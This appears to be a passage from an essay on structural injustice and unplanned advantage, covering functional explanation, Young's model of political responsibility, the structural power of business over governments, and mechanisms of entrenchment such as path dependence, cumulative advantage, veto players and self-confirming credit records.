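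But anyone who calls an unplanned result unjust because it is correctable should have a remedy in mind and some reason to expect it to work. In the encyclopedia's example, a power cut makes ice scarce and its price rises to twelve dollars. If the government caps the price at two dollars in the name of fairness, there is less ice, and people who want cold beer can buy some of what others need to keep insulin cool. The cap leaves some of the neediest people worse off. If there is no such remedy, Hayek's word for the result, "misfortune", may be the better one.

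### Does the rule exist because it favours them?

The neighbour in the lenders' town also suspected that the forty families were keeping the scoring rule in place. He might reason that since the rule favours them, that must be why it exists. People often make this inference about landlords, banks and economic systems. It fails for the hotelier, since the law favours him but exists because of the bats.

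A functional explanation accounts for something by its useful effects. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists for relying on such explanations. He accepted a more modest claim, quoted in the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), that a practice may benefit a dominant group without anyone intending or recognising it. This claim only describes the practice's effects. To explain the practice by its effects, one also has to say how they keep it going. Elster thought Marxists skipped that step and wrote as if history had purposes that nobody held. He also complained that they could make any evidence fit. If a government hurt capitalists this year, for example, they said it was protecting capitalism in the long run.

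G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher, defended functional explanation because he needed it to make sense of Marx. Marx seems to have believed both that a society's technology explains its economic system and that capitalism drives technology forward. Cohen reconciled these claims by arguing that capitalism exists when it does because it develops technology, and that another system would replace it if it stopped doing so.

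Elster asked what would make that happen. Biologists can answer the same question about birds' hollow bones, because birds whose bones helped them fly left more descendants. Cohen called such a story an "elaboration" and accepted that functional explanations need one, but he denied that we must know it before we can accept the explanation. We can know that a vase broke because somebody dropped it without knowing the physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even before Darwin an atheist could reasonably have said that birds have hollow bones because these help them fly. He would have seen so many well-adapted animals that the general pattern was hard to doubt.

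Cohen's argument seems right in principle, but it is less useful for societies than for birds, because there are thousands of bird species and only a handful of economic systems, whose histories have influenced one another. According to the encyclopedia, the historical evidence for Cohen's own example is also patchy, since some societies stagnated for long periods without a revolution. Alan Ryan writes in *Can Marxism be rescued?* (London Review of Books) that Cohen eventually agreed with Elster that Marx's explanations of this kind couldn't be defended.

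If an arrangement favours some people, two kinds of evidence would support the inference that it exists because it favours them. One is a mechanism by which the benefit helps preserve the arrangement. The beneficiaries might spend some of their gains on lobbying for it, or competition might drive out anyone who does things differently. An investigator can look for donations in the first case and bankruptcies in the second. In Hayward's history of American mortgages, the programme gave its beneficiaries a reason to defend segregation, which is part of such a mechanism.

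The other sort of evidence is comparison. If the arrangement exists because of the benefit, it should weaken where the benefit disappears. To test this, one could look at similar towns where the favoured families lost their advantage for an unrelated reason, and see whether the rule changed soon afterwards. Without many such towns, the explanation has to rest mostly on evidence of the mechanism.

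If all forty families won a lottery and never needed to borrow again, the lenders would still score everyone else, so the families' advantage is a by-product of the rule and doesn't explain it. The rule's usefulness to each lender does help to explain it, because a lender that dropped it alone would probably have to bring it back or go out of business. But nine in ten of the 360 excluded households would repay, so the lenders are together turning away 324 good customers. As a group, they may be losing money on a rule that each of them is right to follow, which makes them more like the skippers than the neighbour thinks.

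Even a good functional explanation may explain only why an arrangement lasts, not how it began. *What Functions Explain* describes a similar worry about living things, that a trait's benefit might have played no part in how the trait arose. The scoring rule might have begun as one clerk's habit. Competition would still preserve it, and we would learn nothing about how to end it by looking for the clerk.

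### What gainers and participants owe

The neighbour also complained that the forty families owe him something. It isn't obvious why they would if they aren't keeping the rule in place and haven't broken any other rule.

Young thinks we struggle with this because our usual idea of responsibility comes from the law. Under her "liability model", we look for the person whose action caused the harm, check that he acted voluntarily and knew enough, and then punish him or make him pay. Strict liability can also make people pay for harm they didn't intend or couldn't control. She considers this model indispensable for muggers and negligent landlords, but it can't assign responsibility for Sandy's trouble, because nobody can say which purchase or planning decision caused which part of it.

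For such cases she proposes a political responsibility without blame, which Hayward adopted from her and which her later work calls the social connection model. Finding one guilty party doesn't excuse the others from this responsibility. A court treats a crime as a departure from normal life, but in these cases normal life itself needs to change. The purpose is to improve things from now on, so people study the past mainly to understand how the problem arose. Those who share the responsibility have a lot of freedom in deciding what to do, but they have to act with others because nobody can change a housing market alone.

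An obvious objection is that this makes everyone responsible for everything. Young accepts that nobody can attend to every injustice they are connected with. She suggests that people give priority to the most serious injustices, and consider how much power they have over the outcome, how much they gain from it and what interest they have in changing it. Officials and bank executives can do more than a well-off tenant, but they often have the strongest interest in leaving things alone, and then others have to put pressure on them. Sandy shares the responsibility too, though this doesn't mean she is to blame. She understands the problem better than most people, and Young thinks those in her position should often take the lead.

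According to Young, people who gain from an unjust structure have a special responsibility to help change it, because they can adapt to a fairer one without serious hardship. This reason is sensible, but it depends on their ability to adapt, not on where their money came from. A rich newcomer who moved to the lenders' town last week could adapt as easily as one of the forty families. If the families have a greater responsibility than he does, it must be either because their borrowing helps sustain the pattern or because there is something wrong with keeping an unfair advantage. Young relies on the first reason. Someone who thinks that undeserved gains create obligations by themselves would need a further argument, and would have to apply it to the hotelier and his bats.

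In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after Young's death, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young's account never counts past failures against anyone, because it treats responsibility as always concerning the future. If people have a responsibility now and ignore it, then in ten years they will have failed to do something they ought to have done. That seems to be a fault, and it seems natural to blame them for it.

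Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder to get them to work together. This is often true, and it may be a good reason to keep quiet about someone's guilt at a public meeting, but it doesn't show that the person isn't guilty.

Nussbaum's objection seems right, but it applies more easily to some people than to others. A housing minister who knows about the shortage, has the money and the powers to reduce it, and does nothing for ten years has plainly failed. McKeown would also hold him morally responsible, as she does any agent who could relieve a structural injustice but doesn't. It is harder to say what the buyer of a renovated flat has failed to do. Young leaves her free to choose among many causes and many ways of helping, so missing one meeting is not a fault. But if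 she does nothing for any of those causes in twenty years, her freedom to choose among them hardly excuses her.

Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, bases political responsibility on a person's position in a structure. Her account concerns structural domination, so it applies to the lenders' town only if the 360 families are dominated there. She argues that existing approaches, including Young's, pay too little attention to the power people exercise when they try to help. In her view, people who dominate, people who are dominated and the peripheral agents who sustain the structure share political responsibility, because each reproduces the structure by occupying a position in it. They should acknowledge that position and try to undermine it. This responsibility is separate from moral responsibility for how they act in that position. Bystanders who play no part in the structure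 have only a limited responsibility to support those trying to change it.

Suppose that the head of one of the forty families in the lenders' town feels bad about his luck and offers to co-sign loans for neighbours who have no credit record. Ten of them open shops. On the moral side of Gädeke's distinction, he may deserve only praise. But the ten shopkeepers now need to stay on good terms with him, and the scoring rule has not changed. Politically, he would do better to campaign for a law that counted rent payments as credit history, because then his signature would be worth no more than anyone else's.

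## A studied case: governments that depend on private investment

Most remedies for the lenders' town require a government to pass a law. But elected governments rely on private firms for jobs and tax revenue, so they may avoid laws that would discourage investment, even if no firm has complained. People in Gary stayed quiet about pollution for years because they expected U.S. Steel to object, and some political scientists think whole countries are in a similar position.

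### The market as a prison

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, founded the pluralist school with Dahl, but by the late 1970s he no longer believed business was just one interest group among many. In "The Market as Prison" (1982) he argued that many reforms automatically trigger punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the examples of doubling the minimum wage overnight and imposing the strictest possible environmental rules on industry. Some voters might like either policy, but no political party would adopt it.

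In an invented example, a brewery's directors plan a second bottling plant that would cost £10 million and earn £900,000 a year. Then the government proposes a strict law on river pollution, which would cost the plant £400,000 a year. The return would fall from 9% to 5%, too little to justify the risk, so the directors drop the plan. They aren't protesting, and some of them may like clean rivers. But 300 firms make similar decisions, and each would have hired 40 people, so 12,000 jobs are never created. Voters blame the government for unemployment and remove it at the next election. The next government would also like clean rivers, but it remembers what happened and doesn't try to regulate pollution.

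By that stage, nobody proposes the law, so investment doesn't fall and no lobbyist needs to visit a minister. A researcher who counted victories in open disputes, as Dahl did in New Haven, would find no dispute to count.

In a market economy, firms decide whether to invest, so the government can't order the brewery to build. Officials have to offer incentives, such as subsidies, tax breaks, roads and trained workers. In his earlier book *Politics and Markets* (1977), quoted in Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom writes that an official who understands this will give business a privileged position. The official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", and doesn't have to admire businessmen either.

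The punishment is a form of power, and not just a sign that a reform is bad, because it depends on what the reform does to profits, regardless of its benefits to everyone else. Clean water might be worth far more to the people downstream than the bottling plant is to anyone, and the brewery would still drop the plant. Farrelly accepts that a government may be protecting people when it refuses a reform, for example if doubling the minimum wage would put huge numbers of them out of work.

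Lindblom claimed that the market represses reform, not that it makes reform impossible. Governments have introduced pensions, factory inspections and minimum wages, and firms have kept investing. The theory therefore needs to explain which reforms get through and when.

### Officials who protect business unprompted

In his debate with Miliband about why the state serves capital, Poulantzas attributed it to the system but left the mechanism rather abstract. The American sociologist Fred Block tried to supply a concrete mechanism in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin has republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He started from a division of labour. Capitalists understand their own profits but generally don't know what would keep the whole system going. Officials, whatever their politics, have to think about the wider economy because a slump reduces tax revenue, makes it harder to borrow and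 erodes public support for the government.

Firms decide how much to invest partly on specific grounds, such as wages and the size of the market. They also make vaguer judgements about the country, such as whether taxes will rise and whether workers are under control. Block called the sum of these vaguer judgements business confidence. If it falls, investment falls too, so owners have a veto over policy in their collective role as investors, even though they don't meet to coordinate.

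Business confidence is a crude guide even to the interests of business owners. It can fall when a reform raises taxes, even if the reform would help capitalism survive. It recovers when order is restored after political unrest, however brutally. French businessmen welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup in 1851 even though it was directed against their own representatives in parliament. Structural power can therefore help put an authoritarian government in office. Block thought this made capitalism especially vulnerable to such regimes, which may then act against the general interests of capital.

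Block also described what happens to a left-wing government that tries to push through major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, which causes the expected inflation, and money leaves the country. Unless the government gives up at this point, it has to control prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frightens firms that had not been worried before. Investment collapses, unemployment rises and shops run short of goods. The government could take over the firms, but it has promised its voters a gradual transition and they aren't ready for a takeover. It loses office through an election, defections in parliament or a military coup.

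Block thought conspiracies against such a government were "basically superfluous", since ordinary business decisions were enough to paralyse it. His scenario draws partly on Chile under Salvador Allende, but the United States did conspire against Allende. A Senate committee later found that the CIA had spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile in the three years before the 1973 coup. Allende might have fallen anyway, but his case can't show that the conspiracy was unnecessary.

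The theory better explains when governments can carry out large reforms. Block noticed that states expanded dramatically during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war, the government controls the movement of money abroad, military orders keep factories busy, and a firm that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment is already so low that a further fall is a weak threat. Once the economy recovers, owners regain their veto. This also partly answers the objection that market reactions only reveal bad news, because the strength of the veto depends on arrangements, such as free movement of capital, that governments can change and sometimes have changed.

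Skocpol (1980) examined the New Deal, the American response to the Depression of the 1930s, and concluded that neo-Marxist theories of every kind gave too little weight to state and party organisations. The Depression weakened business confidence in many countries, but their governments responded very differently. Block's theory can explain why they all had more freedom than usual, but not how each used it.

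### Taxes in force and taxes that investors expect

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test whether the argument is consistent. They found that the argument is false for policies already in place. With the right taxes and transfers, governments can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way while private investment continues. However, the argument may be true for policies that investors expect but governments haven't yet introduced.

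Suppose, for example, that an owner has one unit of profit, which she can spend now or invest for a year at a return of 10%. The government taxes only what she consumes, at 20%. If she spends the unit now, she gets 0.80 of consumption. If she invests it, she has 1.10 next year, which gives her 0.88 after the same tax. She therefore gets 1.10 units of later consumption for each unit she gives up now (0.88 / 0.80), the same as she would with no tax.

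| Tax now | Tax next year | Consumption given up now | Consumption gained next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

If the owner expects the tax to rise from 20% to 50%, she would do better to spend her money now than to invest it, because investing would mean giving up 0.80 now to get 0.55 later. A steady tax of 50% takes much more from her than a steady tax of 20%, but it doesn't make investing any less attractive compared with spending.

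In this example, an expected tax rise from 20% to a little over 27% cancels the whole return. So does a one-in-four chance of a rise to 50%, if the owner goes by the average outcome. An opposition party that might win the next election could therefore reduce investment without taking office.

This is a particular problem for democracies, because they usually debate a tax before introducing it, and the costs begin during the debate, before any benefits. A government can shorten the wait by acting fast or by applying the tax from the day of the announcement. Both methods leave less time for discussion, and investors who have been surprised once may expect it to happen again.

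The kind of tax matters too. If the government taxed the return on investment itself, a steady 20% tax would reduce the reward from 1.10 to 1.08, and a steady 50% tax to 1.05. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) extended their result to countries that let capital move freely. They found that governments can still collect substantial taxes on uninvested profits without affecting private investment, as long as taxes are stable and investors don't expect them to rise. They concluded that mobile capital wasn't a compelling explanation for the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

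The models show what a government could do in favourable conditions. It would have to tell spending from investment, stop owners from hiding their spending abroad, and convince them that the tax rate will stay the same next year. The last condition is the hardest, because no parliament can bind the next one. Still, the result weakens Lindblom's prison argument a good deal. Owners' power to deter a tax depends partly on what they expect, and politicians, newspapers and business associations can all influence those expectations.

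### Lobbying and structure at the same time

Researchers contrast structural power with instrumental power, which business gets from lobbying, donations and personal ties to politicians. In practice the two nearly always occur together, and Lindblom described both. A 1978 review of *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books summarised him as saying that businessmen can "extort favors" from governments because they can and do threaten poor performance. A threat requires someone to make it, so this goes beyond the brewery example. The review also mentions that officers of Mobil Oil bought a newspaper advertisement to attack the book.

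Blokland's main example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about 2.5 million people and an annual GDP of about 74 billion euros. The factory cost an estimated five billion euros and was expected to create 12,000 jobs initially. Other German states wanted it too. The authorities had to change zoning plans, clear 300 hectares of forest, move a railway station two kilometres and find a lot of water in Germany's driest region. Brandenburg's government was willing to do this because the state had lost about a million inhabitants since reunification.

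But Elon Musk also met the state's premier and its economy minister, and Tesla complained to a court that German permit procedures were incompatible with the urgency of climate change. The minister posted photographs of the factory that he had taken from a plane. The law still constrained Tesla to some extent. Environmental tests and residents' objections meant that it had only provisional permits, and the opening slipped from July 2021 to March 2022. Brandenburg might have done nearly all of this for an investor who never visited, but we can't tell from this case because Musk did visit.

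Even if structural power works by itself, firms have reasons to spend so much on lobbying. Block thought capitalists lobby mainly for their own contracts and tax relief, and that the overall effect on how officials think is only "the icing on the cake of class rule". Lobbyists can also exaggerate the danger to investment. An official knows that a new rule may reduce investment but not by how much, and the people who know best have a reason to give him a high figure. If he believes them, he gives way to prevent a fall in investment that might never have happened.

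### Banks, export taxes and digital services

A better way to separate the two is to find firms that lobby equally hard but differ in how much they depend on a government. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke did this in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), which compares the rescues of October 2008. Both governments wanted to put public money into healthy banks as well as weak ones, so that accepting it wouldn't mark a bank as failing. In Washington, the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks, and all nine accepted a total of $125 billion, including Wells Fargo, which didn't want the money. In London, HSBC refused, and the government ended up putting £37 billion into RBS and the merging Lloyds and HBOS, all much weaker banks than HSBC.

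Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. HSBC could defy the British authorities because most of its revenue came from outside Britain, while the healthy American banks depended on the American market and had to comply with their own authorities. Weak lobbying probably doesn't explain why the American banks gave in, since they were famous for their influence in Washington.

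HSBC's managers used their position deliberately, unlike the brewery's directors. Culpepper and Reinke therefore distinguish structural power that works automatically from structural power that firms use strategically. Their comparison covers only two countries and a few banks, so other differences could have contributed, such as how hard each government was willing to push.

In *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015), Tasha Fairfield compared attempts to tax business and the rich in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, relying heavily on interviews with politicians, officials and business leaders. She defines business as having structural power over a policy if officials hold back because they expect the policy to reduce investment. Under this definition, structural power varies from one tax to another, and a researcher can find that it was absent.

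In Chile, a tax break that mostly helped high earners survived for years. Fairfield attributes much of this to business's close ties with right-wing parties. In 2005, the right's presidential candidate attacked the government over inequality. The president challenged the right to help him abolish the tax break, and Congress soon abolished it. In Argentina in 2008, soybean prices were so high that the government had little reason to think a higher export tax would stop farmers planting. That proved correct, but farmers blocked roads for months, and the Senate rejected the tax on the vice-president's casting vote.

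This method depends on what officials say about their own motives. An official who gave way to a donor may prefer to say he was worried about jobs. Interviewing several people on different sides helps, but it can't solve the problem, because officials may not know which reason moved them.

Technology companies can withdraw a service as well as an investment. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia over a proposed law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. Facebook's power was structural, since it came from Australia's dependence on a private service, but the company used it deliberately and in public.

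A more recent case shows how easy it is to mistake the source of the pressure. In June 2025, Canada dropped its 3% tax on large companies' revenue from digital services the day before the first payments were due. President Trump had just broken off trade talks over the tax, which American technology companies had spent years lobbying against. The decisive pressure that week came from an identifiable person, Trump, through his trade policy, but someone who knew only that Canada had dropped the tax might guess that it feared losing investment.

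### Do rich Americans get the policies they want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied business power across many policies in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people at the 90th percentile, recorded which major interest groups took sides, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

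Changes favoured by one in five of the well-off happened about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for changes favoured by four in five. Interest groups also had a clear effect, and business groups had a larger one than groups with a mass membership. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

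Many journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy. Omar Bashir replied in 2015 that the statistical test probably greatly underestimated ordinary citizens' influence. Well-off and middle-income Americans tended to want the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78), so their effects on policy are hard to separate. The model also explained less than a tenth of the variation in what the government did.

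J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took a simpler approach in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), comparing what the majority of each group wanted. They found that the two majorities agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the remaining 185, the rich had a small advantage, getting their way 53% of the time to the middle class's 47%, or roughly 98 times to 87. Counting majorities treats a two-point gap the same as a thirty-point one, so it could miss influence that shows up mainly when people disagree strongly.

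Lindblom would probably have been more interested in the 90%. In 1977 he thought it extraordinary that "masses of voters vote very much like their elites", and he attributed this partly to business's influence over what people hear and read. If he was right, the agreement is partly a result of business power. But people on different incomes may simply want many of the same things, and Polsby's objection applies to anyone who says their real wishes are different.

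These data can't settle the argument about investment. The study's "economic elites" are households at the 90th percentile, which had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, so they are closer to well-paid professionals than to factory owners. Pollsters also mostly ask about proposals that are already under discussion. If Lindblom and Block are right, the reforms that investors would punish most severely seldom get that far, so surveys rarely ask about them.

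### A known class with nobody in charge

The owners of firms are as easy to list as the forty families in the lenders' town. But in *Revising state theory* (1987), Block writes that the Rockefellers and their colleagues benefit from capitalism without controlling it. He adds that people often find it comforting to believe that such people are in control, because then at least someone is.

One way to test this is to imagine different owners. The reviewer of *Politics and Markets*, a democratic socialist, hoped for an economy with markets and worker-run firms but no concentrated private ownership. Suppose the workers owned the brewery. They would be less likely to move production abroad, and some of them would drink from the river. But they would still ask whether a second plant was worth the money, and at a return of 5% they might decide against building it too. The government would then have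 to worry about the workers' confidence. This suggests that part of the advantage comes with the position of deciding on investment, and that whoever holds that position becomes a positional beneficiary.

Lindblom himself limits this point by arguing that managers have wide discretion, because customers can only refuse to buy and the market doesn't dictate where to build, which technology to use or what to pay executives. A small brewery with fierce competitors may have to drop plans for a plant that would earn 5%, while a very large company can often afford to build it. Market pressure is therefore a better excuse for small firms than for large ones, and large firms make the decisions that governments worry about most.

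Owners also organise to defend their position. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission asked 345 American corporations how much profit they made on each product line. Block reports that 117 refused and went to court. He thinks they suspected that a government with this information might later try to direct their investment. Those 117 companies were named parties in a dispute over who would control investment.

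The case fits power without a ruler better than power without identifiable beneficiaries. The brewery and the other 299 firms are a clear example of the first. HSBC and Facebook had names, intentions and someone to negotiate with, even though their strength came from their position. The 1978 reviewer thought that even then "domination" was the wrong word, because businessmen exercise their power piecemeal and are subject to democratic controls, though these rarely work well. A neo-republican might question how much such controls are worth.

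The difference matters to a government that wants to pass the river law. If one large company says it will leave, ministers can ask to see its accounts, find out where it earns its revenue, and perhaps pass the law anyway if they think it is bluffing. That approach doesn't work with 300 firms that have made no threats. Ministers would do better to phase the law in on a fixed timetable that firms believe, or to agree on the same law with neighbouring countries, so that a bottling plant would be no cheaper to run across the border.

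## How advantage becomes entrenched

The forty favoured families in the lenders' town owe their position to grandparents who happened to live near the first bank. Several processes can stop the effects of such a small accident from fading within a generation or two, even if nobody plans the result. Some of these processes increase an advantage, while others only prevent people from undoing it.

### Increasing returns and path dependence

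Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined two new technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each new user makes a technology more useful to later adopters.

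Suppose buyers value the technology they naturally prefer by an extra ten points, and each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value. At first, everyone picks their own favourite, and the gap in users between technologies A and B rises and falls at random. Eventually, one of them gets more than ten users ahead. From then on, even people who prefer the other technology do better by joining the leader, so the lead only grows. Arthur proved that one technology is certain to take over. Nobody can tell in advance which one it will be, and it may be the one that serves people worse in the long run.

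Chance starts this process, and Arthur listed four things that sustain it: high set-up costs, skills people gain by using the technology, the benefits of using what others use, and the expectation that the leader will win. The shared credit records in the lenders' town have all four. They were expensive to set up, and lenders have learned to read them. Each lender's reports make the records more useful to the other eleven, and households try to build a record because they expect lenders to ask for one. A lender who would rather use rent payment records has to gather them alone.

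The political scientist Paul Pierson applied this reasoning to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). By "path dependence" he meant that each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back. He thought politics was especially prone to it. A firm with a bad product may lose its customers to a rival, but everyone has to obey a bad law, and it is often hard to tell which law caused which problem. Most politicians also care more about the next election than about benefits in twenty years. People who win office can also change the rules of the next contest in their own favour, which is one way an unplanned advantage can turn into power for a particular group.

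An arrangement can be hard to leave without being a bad one. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of an inferior technology that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak, and that its inventor may have been involved in the best-known test. A critic of the lenders' scoring rule therefore has to show not only that people are stuck with it, but that another rule would be better even after counting the cost of switching.

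Increasing returns do less to entrench a convention when everyone can switch together. In 1955, about 83% of Swedish voters rejected a proposal to start driving on the right. Parliament later decided to do it anyway, and the whole country changed sides early one Sunday morning in September 1967. A driver who preferred the right could not have made that change alone.

### Cumulative advantage

A person's early lead can also grow. The American sociologist Robert Merton described this in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which he named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who had noticed that they got too much credit for joint work and their unknown co-authors too little. Credit brings a scientist better laboratories and students, which lead to better work and more credit.

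Over time, an advantage that began as luck partly becomes a difference in ability. A scientist who was only lucky at thirty may be better than his rivals at fifty, because he has had twenty years of better equipment. Similarly, a family that has been able to borrow for three generations may now run a shop better than its neighbours could. An accurate test of present ability would then favour the people who were lucky at the start.

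Luck's contribution is hard to measure because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by repeating the same process several times. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight worlds.

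When participants could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects grew stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues judged quality by the choices of people who saw no counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

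The experiment leaves out part of what Merton described, because a song doesn't improve when people download it. Choosing a song is also free and takes only a few minutes, and people might be less influenced by other people's choices when choosing a mortgage or a surgeon. But the experiment shows that a process can produce clear winners every time, even when those winners have little in common.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then tested whether a false lead could last. They reversed the download counts, so new visitors believed the least popular songs were the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking came true over time. But the best songs climbed back up the ranking, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Cumulative advantage is therefore weakest where the difference in quality is large and people can see it for themselves. Hiding the counts also weakens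 it, and some academic journals similarly hide authors' names from reviewers.

People who fall behind may also give up, which makes the leaders' position safer. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models family lines that compete over many generations. Each generation inherits some power, spends resources to build more, and then fights the other families over a fixed prize. Extra power is worth most when the rivals are closely matched. A family that is far behind gains little from investing, so it invests less and falls further behind.

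In small societies, this competition can keep power evenly spread, but in large enough ones it ends with a few families, or only one, holding all of it. The same process can produce an oligarchy or a dictator, depending on where the families start. This result is a theorem about a model, and it depends on Papazyan's assumption about how power turns into victories. The model also assumes that nothing restrains the competition, so an inheritance tax or a constitution could change the outcome.

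### Veto players and policy drift

An advantage can also last because nobody manages to remove it. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis explained policy stability by how many people or bodies must agree to a change and how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose a law requires lenders to reserve 20% of their loans for households without a credit record, and only the town council and a regional assembly acting together can change it. The council's ideal figure is 30% and the assembly's is 10%, and each prefers figures closer to its ideal. The assembly would block any increase and the council would block any cut, so the figure stays at 20%. If the law reserved nothing, both would agree to a rise to anything below 20%. Giving a third body a veto can never make change easier, and it makes change harder if that body wants a figure below 10% or above 30%.

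People who gain from an existing rule therefore need only one veto player on their side to keep it, while people who want a new rule have to win over all of them.

The effects of a fixed rule can also change as the world around it changes. Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that American social programmes had mostly survived conservative attempts to cut them, but Americans had become less secure because jobs and families changed while the programmes stayed much the same. As employers stopped offering health insurance, for example, the government didn't expand its own programmes enough to cover everyone who lost it.

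The federal minimum wage is a simpler case. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009, and the law doesn't adjust it for inflation. By 2025, prices had gone up by about half, so the same $7.25 bought about a third less. No member of Congress had to vote for that cut. In April 2014, 54 senators voted to move ahead with an increase to $10.10 and 42 voted against, but Senate rules required 60 votes. (The House of Representatives, which the Republicans controlled, would probably have been a second obstacle.)

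Drift may begin without anyone intending it, but people who block a proposed update do so deliberately. In a later book, *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), Hacker and Pierson argued that much American drift was deliberate in this way, with organised groups working to prevent updates that would have cost them money.

Lawmakers can prevent drift by linking a figure to prices or by giving a law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win a new vote. Another authority can also step in, as thirty American states had done by 2025 by setting a minimum wage above the federal one. Removing veto players would be riskier. The mayor in the other town rules unchecked because he faces so few of them, and a court that can stop a mayor from abolishing elections may also be able to stop a council from reforming credit.

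### A record that confirms itself

Lenders also learn from the loans they make. In the original story, they never lend to the 360 households without a record, so they never learn whether those households would repay. Suppose instead that they lend to some newcomers. They share a file of ten past repayments, six from established families and four from newcomers. For each new loan, they choose a group at random with a probability equal to its share of the file, so established families have a 60% chance of getting the first one. If the borrower repays, the lenders add the repayment to the file. In both groups, nine in ten borrowers repay.

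Mathematicians know this process as a Pólya urn. An urn contains six red balls and four black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. (Defaults add nothing to the file, so they slow the process down without changing where it leads.)

One might expect the file to show, in time, that the two groups are equally reliable, but it never does. After the next repayment it has 11 entries. There is a 60% chance that seven of them belong to established families and a 40% chance that only six do, so their expected share is

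(0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6) / 11 = 6.6 / 11 = 60%.

The same calculation works at every later step, and the expected share stays at 60% for ever.

That is an average over many towns that start the same way. In any single town, the share fluctuates at first and then settles near a level that depends mostly on luck in the early loans. Across all the towns, the long-run shares follow a Beta(6,4) distribution, a hump-shaped curve whose two parameters are the starting counts, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The established families end up with more than 80% of the file in about one town in twelve, and the newcomers overtake them in about a quarter of towns. A lender in any one town would see a stable pattern across thousands of repayments and could easily mistake it for a real difference between the two groups.

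Luck matters less when the history is longer. If the file had started with 600 entries from established families and 400 from newcomers, the standard deviation would be about 0.015, and the newcomers would have almost no chance of overtaking the established families.

The outcome is worse if the lenders always choose the group that is ahead. The newcomers stay at four entries while the established group's total keeps growing, so its share approaches 100%.

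| How lenders choose | File after 90 more entries (established–newcomers) | Long-run share of established families |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the file | 60–40 on average, with wide variation | Anything, following Beta(6,4) |
| Always the group ahead | 96–4 | 100% |
| In proportion, with a correction | About 51–49 | 50% |

The correction in the last row comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). The file is misleading because it counts repayments without adjusting for how many loans each group received. The correction discounts each group's repayments by how often the lenders chose that group. While established families get 60% of the loans, the lenders randomly leave 60% of those families' repayments out of the file, along with 40% of the newcomers' repayments. Out of 1,000 loans, the established families receive 600, repay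 540 and add 216 entries to the file. The newcomers receive 400, repay 360 and also add 216. The lenders update the percentages as the file changes, and the file moves towards an even split, which is correct for two equally reliable groups.

This can't help a group that never gets a loan, because there are no repayments to adjust. Somebody has to make a few loans that the file doesn't support, but nobody in the lenders' town wants to pay for them.

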